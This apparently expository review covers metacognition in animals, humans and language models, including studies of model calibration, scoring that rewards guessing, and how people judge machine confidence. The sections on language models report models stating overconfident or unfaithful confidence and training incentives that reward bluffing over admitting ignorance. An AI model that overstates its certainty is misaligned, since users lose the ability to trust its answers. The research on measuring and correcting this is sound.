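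Whether explicit metacognition is unique to humans depends on what "explicit" means. If it requires a verbal report, other animals lack it by definition. *Knowing Ourselves Together* (Heyes, Bang and colleagues, 2020) defines explicit metacognition as conscious and held in working memory, so other mental work interferes with it. An animal could in principle meet this definition, though the paper leaves open whether explicit metacognition needs language. The paper also cites experiments in which researchers shut down part of the prefrontal cortex in rodents and monkeys, which changed how well the animals judged their choices but not how well they chose. This suggests that animals have a separate process for evaluating choices, but it may be automatic.

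### Feelings of doubt without concepts of mind

Proust argues that an agent can monitor its own thinking without having any concept of belief, knowledge or doubt. She calls this procedural metacognition. The brain picks up cues, such as how quickly an answer comes to mind, and learns which of them have predicted success. It uses these cues to produce a feeling of ease or difficulty, which guides the decision to carry on or give up without the agent having to think "I don't know this".

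Proust's evidence includes a study by Louise Goupil and Sid Kouider, in which infants of 12 and 18 months watched someone hide a toy in one of two boxes. After a delay, they pointed to a box and were allowed to search it, but the toy was in a pocket they could not reach. They tended to search longer when they had pointed to the right box. Proust argues that if they were only responding to the strength of a memory, their persistence should have varied only with the delay. But memories can differ in strength after the same delay, and a strong one could make an infant both more accurate and more persistent.

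In another study, children of about three and a half tried to remember which animal went with which object and rated their confidence on a row of faces. Their ratings were no higher for the pairs they remembered than for those they had forgotten. But they looked longer at the confident faces after a right answer, so their gaze was a better indication of what they knew than their explicit ratings.

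The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks that calling such processes metacognitive makes the term trivial, because many systems in the brain monitor and correct themselves, including those that control movement, and nobody calls them all metacognitive. In his view, an uncertain animal is asking about the world, just as a person can wonder what kind of bird is in a tree without thinking about her own ignorance. Proust replies that automatic corrections drive behaviour directly, whereas metacognitive feelings are conscious and the agent can choose whether to act on them.

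Proust acknowledges that much of this dispute is about words. She and Carruthers both accept that an animal can seek information without representing its beliefs as beliefs. Her claim that the feelings are conscious matters more here, because it would mean that conscious doubt existed long before human conversation. She supports this claim only indirectly, by citing similarities between animals and humans in behaviour and brain structure, and by arguing that an animal needs conscious feelings to weigh uncertainty against reward.

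Even if Proust is right, people might still be the only animals that can hold a doubt in mind and discuss it. Heyes and colleagues' definition already excludes automatic feelings of ease, including conscious ones. The claim that humans are unique is therefore compatible with Proust's argument, but only if it concerns what people do with feelings of doubt and not the feelings themselves.

### Learning what a feeling of doubt means

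Heyes and colleagues propose that people learn much of their explicit metacognition from each other. They divide it into three skills, which are distinguishing metacognitive feelings from other feelings, interpreting them, and expressing them in ways that others understand. Someone who is afraid of bears, for example, needs the first skill to avoid mistaking her fear for uncertainty about whether she has seen one. People made a similar mistake in one experiment, where a briefly flashed picture of a disgusted face slightly altered their confidence in an unrelated judgement.

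The evidence is strongest for interpretation. People tend to believe statements that are easy to read. But when experimenters made false statements easy to read and true ones hard, people began to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. Teachers give a similar lesson when they warn pupils that an obvious answer on a multiple-choice test may be a trap.

This kind of learning can carry over from one task to another. Heyes and colleagues describe a training experiment in which people received feedback on their confidence in visual judgements. Their confidence then matched their accuracy more closely in a memory task as well. In another experiment, researchers randomly assigned people to learn either mindfulness meditation or facts about nutrition. Those who learned to meditate later had higher metacognitive sensitivity in a memory test.

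These experiments show that teaching can change metacognition, but not that people would lack it without teaching. Comparing cultures could help settle how much metacognition depends on teaching. Students in the United States, Australia and New Zealand express more confidence in their decisions than students in Japan, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Heyes and colleagues doubt that this difference is only a matter of manners, because a region at the front of the brain is more active in Westerners when they assess themselves. But the difference in brain activity could have many causes, and it does not show that the Western students felt more certain.

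Average confidence is also the wrong measure for this purpose, because overconfident people can still be good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. If culture teaches people to judge their own thinking, this ability, called metacognitive sensitivity, should differ between cultures too. In 2020, Heyes and colleagues knew of no study that had compared it across cultures. Nor had anyone used twins to estimate how much genes affect it, although twin studies had found that genes contribute to people's general level of confidence.

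Heyes and colleagues distinguish cultural learning from cultural selection. In cultural learning, a pupil comes to know something because a teacher or model knew it. Cultural selection also requires that some ways of monitoring one's thoughts work better than others, and that more people learn the better ones, so that these spread over generations without anyone having to understand why they work. Heyes and colleagues say they have less evidence for cultural selection, the stronger claim, partly because nobody has seriously investigated it.

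They suggest an experiment that would come closer to testing this. Researchers would train some people to judge their own answers, then pair each of them with an untrained partner on a different task. If the partner's metacognitive sensitivity improved, the trained person would have passed on a way of thinking and not just a habit for one task.

A positive result would still not show that metacognition spread because it helps people cooperate. Schools in the United States and Europe have taught children to set goals, question themselves and notice when a text is hard to follow, and this training improved their reading and mathematics. A child working alone gets these benefits, which could also explain why people pass such skills on.

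### Using mentalizing on oneself

Carruthers argues that metacognition has a different kind of social origin. In his view, people have one system for representing mental states, which evolved for understanding others. They know their own minds by turning this system on themselves, along with cues such as inner speech and bodily feelings. On this account, metacognition could have arisen even if people gained nothing from telling each other how sure they were. A system for understanding others would also have been useful for competing with them.

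*Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* (Nicholson, Williams and colleagues, 2020), which Carruthers co-authored, compared this theory with two rivals. In the first, people use separate systems to understand their own minds and other people's, so damage to one system need not affect the other. In the second, people first know their own minds and then imagine themselves in someone else's place. Supporters of both rivals had predicted that autistic people, who often have difficulty with mentalizing, would have normal metacognition.

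The first experiment tested 25 autistic children and adolescents and 25 others of similar age and IQ. On each of 60 trials, they saw two patches and chose the lighter or the more densely dotted one. In one task, they then answered "yes" or "no" to the question "Are you confident?" In another, which resembled the wagering tests for monkeys, they chose a triangle or a circle instead. Answering "yes" or choosing the triangle won them 30 points if they had picked the right patch and lost them 30 if they hadn't. Answering "no" or choosing the circle won or lost them 10.

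In the second experiment, 160 adults did one of these tasks, either alone or while listening to recorded phrases and naming the speaker's state of mind. For example, they heard "That is horrible" and chose between "disturbed" and "appalled". If metacognition and mentalizing draw on the same limited resource, the extra task should reduce metacognition. In a third experiment, the extra task was to judge whether the speaker was male or female. The table shows average metacognitive sensitivity, measured as meta-d′.

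| | Triangle or circle | "Are you confident?" |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic children and adolescents | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Comparison group | 1.03 | 1.36 |
| Adults with no extra task | 1.38 | 1.76 |
| Adults naming a speaker's state of mind | 1.33 | 1.13 |
| Adults naming a speaker's sex | not tested | 1.14 |
| The same, with the words in reverse order | not tested | 1.43 |

Nicholson and colleagues based their conclusions on metacognitive efficiency, the ratio meta-d′/d′. It was significantly lower in the autistic group when participants answered the question about confidence, but not when they chose a shape. Adults showed the same pattern when they had to name a speaker's state of mind. Nicholson and colleagues conclude that explicit metacognition shares resources with mentalizing. They also conclude that the betting task does not require people to represent their own minds, since an easy choice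 feels good and people who feel good take more risks.

The results of the third experiment are less clear than this conclusion suggests. When the words were in their normal order, average meta-d′ was almost the same whether adults named the speaker's sex or state of mind. The ratio was higher when they named the speaker's sex, but the difference was barely significant. Hearing an emotional sentence might make people think about the speaker's mind even when they only have to name the speaker's sex, which is why the researchers also used reversed sentences. But choosing between two new emotion words each time is also harder than repeatedly choosing between "male" and "female", and Nicholson and colleagues acknowledge that the extra load on attention or memory might explain the result.

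They also found no correlation between people's scores on the two tasks, which they take as a further sign that bets do not measure metacognition. This is weak evidence, because Rahnev found that a person's ratio was barely consistent from day to day when researchers calculated it from 50 trials. Scores this unreliable would hardly correlate even if both tasks measured the same ability.

The points system is also a problem. Someone who is 60 per cent sure can expect to gain 6 points from the triangle (0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 30) but only 2 from the circle. The triangle is better whenever the chance of being right is above 50 per cent, so a player maximising expected score would never choose the circle. Those who did were avoiding risk. This applies equally to the "yes" and "no" answers, so it cannot easily explain the difference between the tasks, but it makes both tasks less direct measures of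 confidence.

The evidence on autism is also inconsistent. Carpenter, Williams and Nicholson (2019), in *Putting Your Money Where Your Mouth is*, found that people with more autistic traits judged their own answers less accurately, both among students and in the general population. But autistic adults were as accurate as a comparison group matched for age and IQ, although they took longer. The autistic adults may have reached their judgements in a different way. Wagers may also be accurate without explicit metacognition, as Nicholson and colleagues later argued about their shapes.

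If Nicholson and colleagues are right about the shapes, wagering tests may not show that monkeys represent their own uncertainty. But they warn that monkeys might still use metacognition on a task that people can do without it.

### Overlap in the brain

Friedemann and colleagues describe Anthony Vaccaro and Stephen Fleming's meta-analysis of 47 brain-imaging studies of metacognition. Judgements about one's own thinking involved several regions in the prefrontal cortex and elsewhere. Some of these, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, were also active in studies of mentalizing, but other areas were active only for metacognition or only for mentalizing. The suggested explanation is that the areas specific to metacognition process basic feelings of uncertainty, while the shared areas support conscious thoughts about mental states. That would fit a shared system for explicit metacognition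 alongside an older, private one.

In a 2022 study by Dan Bang and colleagues, people in a brain scanner bet on their own perceptual decisions or those of other players of differing ability. To judge another player's decision, they combined an estimate of that player's ability with an estimate of how hard the decision was, so they could expect even a good player to get a hard decision wrong. This judgement involved brain regions associated with making decisions and regions associated with mentalizing, so confidence in someone else seems to draw on both abilities.

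Activity in the same brain region does not show that the brain is doing the same thing, or which ability came first. One experiment gives some evidence against Carruthers's theory. A brain region usually responds less when it has just processed something related. After people had thought about themselves, part of the frontal cortex responded less when they thought about someone similar to them, but not when they thought about someone dissimilar. This would be expected if people use themselves as a model for understanding others like them.

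### Doubt as a private tool

Knowing how sure you are also has many uses when you work alone. Friedemann and colleagues describe how people use their confidence judgements to set reminders, look for more information and divide up their study time. According to one model, students concentrate on the material they know least well. According to a later one, they skip what they have already mastered, start with the easiest of the rest and stay with each item for as long as they feel they are making progress. In both models, a student who misjudges her own learning will waste time.

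Shea and colleagues treat such private uses as a side effect, because automatic learning already gives one brain access to its own signals. But automatic learning needs experience. Suppose Anna has to give a friend's spare key to a plumber next Thursday. She has never done this before, so she has no past successes or failures to learn from. She can still reason that she often forgets errands and leave herself a note on the door. Explicit knowledge of her own memory helps her even though she doesn't share it with anyone.

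The argument that a solitary person gains little from explicit metacognition therefore works best for familiar tasks. In new situations, explicit doubt could help people both alone and together, and either benefit could have favoured it. Heyes and colleagues predict that social and metacognitive abilities are much more closely linked in humans than in other animals. Such a link would support a social origin, but Carruthers would also expect it, because in his theory people use the same system to understand themselves and others.

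### Whether consciousness needs confidence

In 2014, Shea and colleagues declined to speculate about how these evolutionary steps relate to the emergence of consciousness. In 2019, Shea and Frith took up a related question in *The Global Workspace Needs Metacognition*. According to global workspace theory, many brain processes work separately, and information becomes conscious when a shared system makes it available to all of them for use in speech, reasoning and memory. Shea and Frith argue that this system can only work well if the information comes with an estimate of its reliability.

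If Anna glimpses a car on her left but hears an engine on her right, for example, she can use her confidence in each signal to compare them on a common scale before deciding which way to step. Proust similarly argues that conscious feelings are a "common currency" for weighing uncertainty against risks and rewards.

However, a common scale does not seem to require consciousness. The brain can combine sight and touch according to their reliability without conscious effort. Friedemann and colleagues also cite a study that found neurons in rats that represent confidence in the same way for smells and sounds. These findings are compatible with Shea and Frith's claim that a workspace needs estimates of confidence, since that claim allows such estimates to occur elsewhere too.

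Carruthers's complaint about triviality applies here too. If a percept counts as metacognitive whenever it carries an estimate of its own reliability, nearly all conscious perception is metacognitive, even in a creature that has never thought about its own mind. Shea and colleagues can answer that their definition always included such estimates, provided the brain uses them. But using such an estimate is far from being able to think "I'm doubtful" and say so.

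It is also possible that the brain has no general signal of confidence. Friedemann and colleagues suggest that separate cues, such as hesitation or a lack of familiarity, might each influence behaviour directly. This would help explain why studies have linked confidence to many brain regions, although differences between the tasks could also be responsible. Without a common signal, the workspace would lack the scale that Shea and Frith think it needs.

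But if they are right, their claim is a problem for the bolder 2014 hypothesis that conscious metacognition evolved for sharing. Anna needs to compare what she sees with what she hears even when she is alone in the street. Any animal with a global workspace would need to do the same, even if it never cooperated with another.

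## How language models estimate and state their own uncertainty

People now ask language models many of the questions they might once have asked a colleague or neighbour, and they have to decide how far to trust each answer. A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It learns to do this from a large body of human writing, in which people often say how sure or unsure they are. A model can therefore write "I'm fairly confident" even if nothing inside it corresponds to confidence.

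### Where to find a model's confidence

Suppose Anna asks a model when a footbridge in her town opened, and it answers "1912". The most direct way to estimate its confidence is to look at token probabilities. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and it might give "1912" a probability of 0.6. But these probabilities depend on wording as well as facts, because the probability is split among different ways of writing the same answer.

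The probabilities a model assigns to the tokens of its answer can hide its uncertainty if it reasons in writing first. Once the reasoning has settled on an answer, the model is almost certain to repeat it, so those tokens get a high probability whether or not the answer is right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. The average probability of the answer's tokens differed from the true accuracy by 36 percentage points. Yet it separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other measure tested, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.72, where 0.5 is chance.

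Anna could also ask the question ten times. If the model answers "1912" six times, its agreement is 60 per cent. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong, and only the disagreement between them showed any doubt.

Agreement among a model's repeated answers is misleading when the model keeps making the same kind of mistake. When researchers asked a model ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it always answered 2 or 3, although the correct answer is 1. People's confidence is misleading in the same way on questions like the one about Rome and New York.

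Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict whether the model's answer is right. The probe uses the model's activations, the numbers the model computes between reading a question and writing an answer. A probe may not work on unfamiliar questions. Damani and colleagues trained one on HotpotQA, and its estimates were off by 10 points on that question set and by 38 points on others.

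Most users can only ask the model for a number or look for words such as "probably". *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), reports that when Dai asked leading models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, more than 75 per cent of the ratings fell on just three values. A scale from 0 to 20 produced more informative ratings. Words are vaguer still, and Anna cannot develop a shared vocabulary with a model as easily as she could with Ben over an hour of joint decisions.

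These estimates can differ for the same answer. A model might give "1912" a token probability of 0.95 after reasoning, repeat it in six answers out of ten, state a confidence of 90 per cent, and write "The bridge opened in 1912" without a hedge. A claim that a model "knows" how sure it is therefore depends on which estimate researchers measured. The survey gives metacognitive efficiency, the ratio meta-d′/d′, as about 0.85 to 1.05 in a study that used token probabilities and 0.62 to 0.92 in one that used stated numbers. The studies used different models and tasks, so the method may explain only part of the gap.

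### Faithful and ordinary calibration

Ordinary calibration compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy, while faithful calibration compares the uncertainty a model expresses with its internal uncertainty. Researchers usually estimate internal uncertainty from how often the model's repeated answers to the same question agree. The table shows three hypothetical models on questions where 60 per cent of each model's answers agree.

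| Stated confidence | Answers right | Faithful? | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | Yes | Yes |
| 60% | 40% | Yes | No |
| 90% | 90% | No | Yes |

If Anna only wants to know whether to believe an answer, the third model is more useful to her than the second. Faithfulness matters for finding out why a model's stated confidence is wrong. The second model's stated confidence matches its internal uncertainty, so the problem is in that uncertainty. If a model had 60 per cent agreement, 60 per cent accuracy and a stated confidence of 90 per cent, the problem would be in the stated confidence, and better reporting alone could fix it.

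Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, measured how faithfully models express their confidence on ten sets of questions. A score of 1 means that expressed and internal confidence match perfectly. With prompts from a method called *MetaFaith* (2025), GPT-5 scored 0.61, Gemini-3-Flash 0.66 and Gemini-3.1-Pro 0.70. These prompts encourage a model to reflect on its confidence or describe the model as having high metacognitive sensitivity.

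Knowing more did not make a model more faithful. With the same kind of prompt, the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.67 for faithfulness, although it answered only 28 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 69 per cent for GPT-5. The prompts raised Llama's faithfulness score from 0.60, but its accuracy fell by three percentage points.

### How well stated confidence separates right from wrong

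A model can be overconfident and still rate its confidence higher when it is right than when it is wrong. Servajean and Servajean tested for this difference with three two-choice tasks. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted the word "the" from it. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5 on at least 10,000 sentences per task. The table shows their metacognitive efficiency.

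| | GPT-5 | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Speech or writing | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Missing "the" | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

All the ratios were reliably below 1, so every model lost some of the information behind its answers when it rated its confidence. The losses were often modest, but a model with a decent ratio can still give ratings that are of little use. On the missing-word task, Mistral was not very good at finding the right answer, and it used two of the five ratings almost exclusively. Its ratings separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

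Servajean and Servajean also tested whether the models used their uncertainty. They warned a model that one of the two possible answers carried a high risk and measured how much evidence it then required before giving that answer. On the speech-or-writing task, changing which answer was risky moved this cut-off by 2.2 standard deviations for GPT-5, 0.7 for DeepSeek and 0.4 for Mistral. Switching answers at random could also produce such a shift, but it would reduce d′, which showed no clear change in 23 of 27 comparisons. The models therefore seem to have changed mainly the answers for which their evidence was weak.

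A survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues describes studies in which commercial models were better than people at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, for instance when predicting the results of American football games. Those studies often used fewer than 50 examples, which is too few to support a general claim. The survey also reports that metacognitive efficiency varies with the subject, so a model that judges its answers well in history may judge them badly in science.

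### Confidence that does not respond to events

A person who has just done badly in a quiz will normally lower her estimate of her score. According to the survey, Cash and colleagues found that models were largely overconfident across several tasks and, unlike people, struggled to adjust their confidence afterwards based on their performance. If a model does not make this adjustment, its user gets no warning that a run of answers has gone wrong.

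A language model can become more confident when another model argues against it. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 three-round policy debates between pairs drawn from ten models. After each speech, the models privately rated their chance of winning from 0 to 100. Only one side can win, so the two ratings should add up to 100. On average, each side began at 73 and ended at 83. In 61.7 per cent of the debates, both sides finished at 75 or more.

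The models might have had good reason to expect a weaker opponent, so Prasad and Nguyen also made them debate copies of themselves. Average confidence still rose from 64 to 75. When the researchers told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50 per cent, they started at 50 and ended at 57. The instructions asked the models to think of their numbers as bets in dollars, which may have made some of the numbers less like probabilities, but that cannot easily explain why the numbers rose after a model had read its opponent's arguments. College debaters in an earlier study were also overconfident, with an average of 65, although their estimates varied far more. The models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may behave differently.

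Sha and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, found that long chains of reasoning made models more accurate but worse at judging which of their answers were right. They suggest that the many intermediate steps make the result harder to evaluate. Training small models on the reasoning of larger ones also made the small models worse at assessing themselves. These findings all come from tasks that involved manipulating digits, so they might not apply to other kinds of question.

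Reasoning about its own uncertainty seems to improve a model's calibration slightly. Damani and colleagues told a model to analyse what might be wrong with its answer before stating its confidence. The model's calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 on other questions. The content of the reasoning may matter more than its length.

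### What models can report about their internal states

When a model states its confidence, it is reporting on the process that produced its answer, so it matters whether models can report on their internal processes. The survey describes an experiment by Li and colleagues based on neurofeedback, in which people watch a measure of their own brain activity and try to change it. The researchers gave models examples linked to a measure of the models' own activations, then asked them to report or change that measure. The models often did better than chance, but only for a small subset of possible activation patterns.

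Other researchers insert a pattern that represents some concept into a model's activations and ask whether the model notices anything. Models sometimes identify the concept, but the ability is fragile. Song and colleagues tested whether models can introspect about their knowledge of language and found no evidence that they can. Cash and Oppenheimer, however, found that GPT-5, unlike the earlier GPT-4o, was about as good as people at describing how much weight it gave to different factors in a decision.

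Language models sometimes contain information about themselves that they do not report. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 cannot estimate how long its own chains of reasoning are, yet smaller models trained on its output carry reliable internal estimates of how far through their reasoning they are. Liu, Gani and colleagues cite similar evidence that models may contain signals that predict their success but not use them to change their behavior. This suggests that developers could improve stated confidence by training models to use information they already contain.

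### Why training rewards guessing

Pretraining, the first stage of training, tends to produce good calibration. The model predicts each token in a large collection of text and receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If it gives 80 per cent to continuations that occur only 60 per cent of the time, lowering those probabilities would reduce the average penalty, so training pushes them down. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, reproduced by Kalai and colleagues, show that the model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy after pretraining but not after later reinforcement learning.

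Even if a model's token probabilities are well calibrated, the confidence it states as a number may not be. When Damani and colleagues asked the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B to state its confidence on HotpotQA, its calibration error was 0.53.

Calibration also doesn't stop a pretrained model from making things up. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn only those in its training text. The share of birthday facts that appear there exactly once estimates how many are missing altogether. Kalai and colleagues show that if this share is 20 per cent, the model should be expected to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid such errors by answering "I don't know" to everything outside a fixed list, but it would no longer imitate the text it learned from.

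Later training could teach a model to express its doubts, but most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used tests they examined scored answers this way. Under this scoring, a model with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know".

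They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. With a chance p of being right, an answer then earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75 per cent, a mistake costs 3 points. A model that is 60 per cent sure would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should say "I don't know".

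This argument about incentives doesn't show how much of current models' overconfidence comes from test scores. Human preferences may also contribute. Developers often train models to produce answers that people rate highly, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one.

### Rewarding honest confidence

The Brier score, which made it costly for Ben to claim 90 per cent confidence when he was only 60 per cent sure, works for models too. If the true chance of being right is p and the model states q, the expected penalty is

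p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right does not depend on q, and the second is zero only when q equals p, so the penalty is lowest when the model reports its confidence honestly.

On its own, this penalty has a loophole. A model could give an answer that is certainly wrong, state a confidence of zero and pay nothing. Damani and colleagues close it by adding a point for a right answer. The expected reward is then

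p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

The model still does best by stating q = p, which earns it p² on average. It also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right, since an answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right earns 0.36 on average and a deliberate mistake, stated with q = 0, earns 0. A logarithmic penalty would not always favour the answer most likely to be right, because an honest answer with a 50 per cent chance would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the deliberate mistake.

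They tested this reward with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the ones that earn more reward more likely. The HotpotQA questions came with some of the relevant paragraphs missing so that the model would sometimes lack the facts it needed.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Area | Calibration error | Calibration error on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
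| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers and honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The model rewarded only for right answers got the same figures it would have got by stating 100 per cent confidence every time. Adding the penalty almost eliminated its calibration error and barely reduced its accuracy. In a second experiment, on mathematics, the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

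The gains were smaller on unfamiliar material, where stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. Its confidence in incompatible answers to the same question should have added up to no more than 100 per cent. The total was close to that on HotpotQA but often higher on other questions.

### Training with metacognitive feedback

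Damani and colleagues reward a model for stating confidence that matches its accuracy. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues mainly reward it for stating confidence that matches its internal confidence, and they add a step in which the model predicts how closely the two match.

The model first writes several responses to a question, with a confidence score for each sentence. Agreement among the responses provides an estimate of its internal confidence, and a sentence counts as faithful if the two figures are close. The model then predicts what share of its sentences are faithful. If the prediction is F_pred and the true share is F_gold, the quality of the prediction is

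Z = 1 − (F_pred − F_gold)²

When a response is more faithful than the average of its group, training multiplies that advantage by 1 + Z. Z is higher when the model more accurately predicts what share of the response's sentences are faithful. If the actual share is 80 per cent, a prediction of 90 per cent gives a Z of 0.99 and a multiplier of 1.99, while a prediction of 30 per cent gives a Z of 0.75 and a multiplier of 1.75. Training rewards accuracy, ordinary calibration and correct formatting separately.

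The researchers trained the model on 2,000 questions from one set and tested it on ten sets. In the table, "ordinary" training uses the same rewards without the multiplier. The Brier score here compares accuracy with the model's internal confidence, and lower is better.

| | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Llama, ordinary | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
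| Llama, metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Qwen, ordinary | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| Qwen, metacognitive feedback | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

Ordinary training raised Qwen's faithfulness to 0.75 on the set used for training, but failed on most of the others. With metacognitive feedback, Qwen scored above 0.8 on all ten sets. Llama gained less, and its Brier score was worse than after ordinary training, so greater faithfulness does not always bring internal confidence closer to accuracy.

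It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the model's predictions about itself. Z stays high even when a prediction is poor, so the multiplier gives much more weight to faithfulness in nearly every case. Comparing training with and without the multiplier cannot separate the effect of this extra weight from the effect of better self-prediction. The largest models Liu, Caciularu and colleagues trained had only 8 billion parameters, and larger ones might respond differently.

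A second model can turn the confidence scores into words, replacing a low score with a phrase such as "it's possible that". Faithfulness stayed at 0.82 or 0.83 after this step, and human judges strongly preferred the wording to an earlier method's, which tended to repeat the same phrases. Developers can change the wording for different readers without retraining the first model.

### Metacognition or imitation

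Some researchers doubt that any of this is metacognition. Liu, Gani and colleagues describe their view as being that a model only reproduces patterns from text in which people examine their own thinking. For example, it could learn to hedge about obscure birthdays because people do, without estimating whether it has information about a particular one. Prompts that describe a model as good at metacognition have been successful, which fits this view because the prompts contain no information about which answers are right. But such prompts could also lead a model to use information it would otherwise ignore.

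If a model has special access to its own uncertainty, its reports should contain information that an outside observer could not work out. Damani and colleagues found mixed evidence for this. They trained a separate classifier to read a model's solutions and predict which were right. On mathematics, the classifier's predictions had an area under the ROC curve of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for the confidence stated by the model they had trained with the honesty reward. A version of that model with some extra preparation only matched the classifier. After training on HotpotQA, however, the model did better than the classifiers on unfamiliar questions, with 0.68 against at most 0.60. The classifiers judged the answers of a different model, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether the advantage came from special access.

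Other evidence comes from how models behave, without asking them about themselves. Ackerman adapted methods from animal research to create games in which a model does better if it acts on what it does and does not know. According to the survey, models could sometimes do this. As with the monkeys that cashed in their tokens, this behaviour shows that something tracks uncertainty, but not that the model or animal is thinking about its own mind.

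Whether a language model's stated confidence is metacognitive also depends on the definition, as it does in the dispute between Proust and Carruthers. Leaving aside whether a model has a mind, its stated confidence could count under Shea and colleagues' definition, which does not require awareness, but only if an internal signal of reliability produced the number. Researchers could test this by altering the signal while keeping the question and answer the same, and checking whether the stated confidence changes with it.

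A model's reports of uncertainty can be meaningful even if it learned from people how to express doubt. If Heyes and colleagues are right, people also learn from each other what their feelings of doubt mean and how to express them. Servajean and Servajean take no position on whether models have real metacognition, because for practical purposes they care only whether confidence ratings predict accuracy.

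It is reasonable to rely on a model's confidence ratings for tasks on which someone has checked them. On new tasks, how the model arrives at its ratings matters more. A model that only imitated human hedging would sound about as confident as people tend to be on each task. It would therefore mislead users by sounding confident on tasks that are hard for it but easy for people, such as counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK".

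## How people read and use an AI partner's confidence

When a person hesitates before answering, their partner can tell that they are unsure. A computer program's response time doesn't give the same clue, because it may depend on the hardware. Programs often don't state their confidence, so people have to guess it from what they can observe and what they already believe about machines.

### The confidence people attribute to machines

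Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, ran seven preregistered experiments, with 52 to 113 participants each, on how people judge another agent's confidence. In the first, people looked at two patches of visual noise and picked the one that contained faint stripes. They then watched another agent do the same task and rated from 0 to 100 how confident it seemed in each choice. They believed they were watching a person on half the trials and a robot on the other half. In fact, a program generated both agents' choices and response times in the same way, from the record of one earlier participant.

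Participants thought the robot was more confident. They still did when both agents responded with machine-like speed and regularity, and when the researchers removed the pictures and called the machine a "computer algorithm". The difference was smaller for questions about which of two countries had more people, and it disappeared when the agents had to name the emotion on a face.

| What the agents did | Confidence attributed to the person | Confidence attributed to the machine |
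|---|---|---|
| Found stripes, with human-like timing | 46 | 54 |
| Found stripes, with machine-like timing | 52 | 64 |
| The same, with the machine called an algorithm | 48 | 57 |
| Compared countries' populations | 59 | 63 |
| Named emotions | 70 | 70 |

People also paid attention to what the agents did. In the first experiment, they gave an average rating of 55 when the agent was right and 45 when it was wrong, and they rated faster choices higher. An easier trial raised the rating if the agent was right but lowered it slightly if the agent was wrong. People's confidence in their own answers follows the same pattern, because someone who makes a mistake on an easy question often notices it. Participants therefore seem to understand well what makes a person sure. But they applied this understanding to the robot too, and speed affected their ratings of the robot even more than those of the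 person.

Participants who were better at judging their own answers did not make finer distinctions when they judged the agents (correlation −0.06). Colombatto and Fleming suggest that people can judge someone else's confidence from behaviour without consulting their own. The lack of correlation is weak evidence for this, because individual scores for metacognitive efficiency are unreliable.

The last experiment tested whether people attribute more confidence to agents they believe to be accurate. Participants first watched two algorithms, one of which was right 79 per cent of the time and the other 54 per cent. The researchers then made the two equally accurate and stopped telling participants which choices were right. Participants still rated the initially more accurate algorithm as more confident (59 versus 55).

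Beliefs about an agent's accuracy therefore affect how confident people think it is. But a 25-point difference in accuracy changed the confidence ratings by less than four points, while the label "robot" or "algorithm" changed them by 9 to 12 points in the experiments with stripes. Either participants expected machines to be far better than people at finding stripes, or, as Colombatto and Fleming suggest, they also have a general tendency to see machines as confident.

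Participants mistakenly kept attributing more confidence to the algorithm than to a person, even after watching it do no better. It was reasonable to expect an unfamiliar algorithm to be good at finding stripes, and the gap in attributed confidence shrank as participants watched more choices, but it had not closed by the end.

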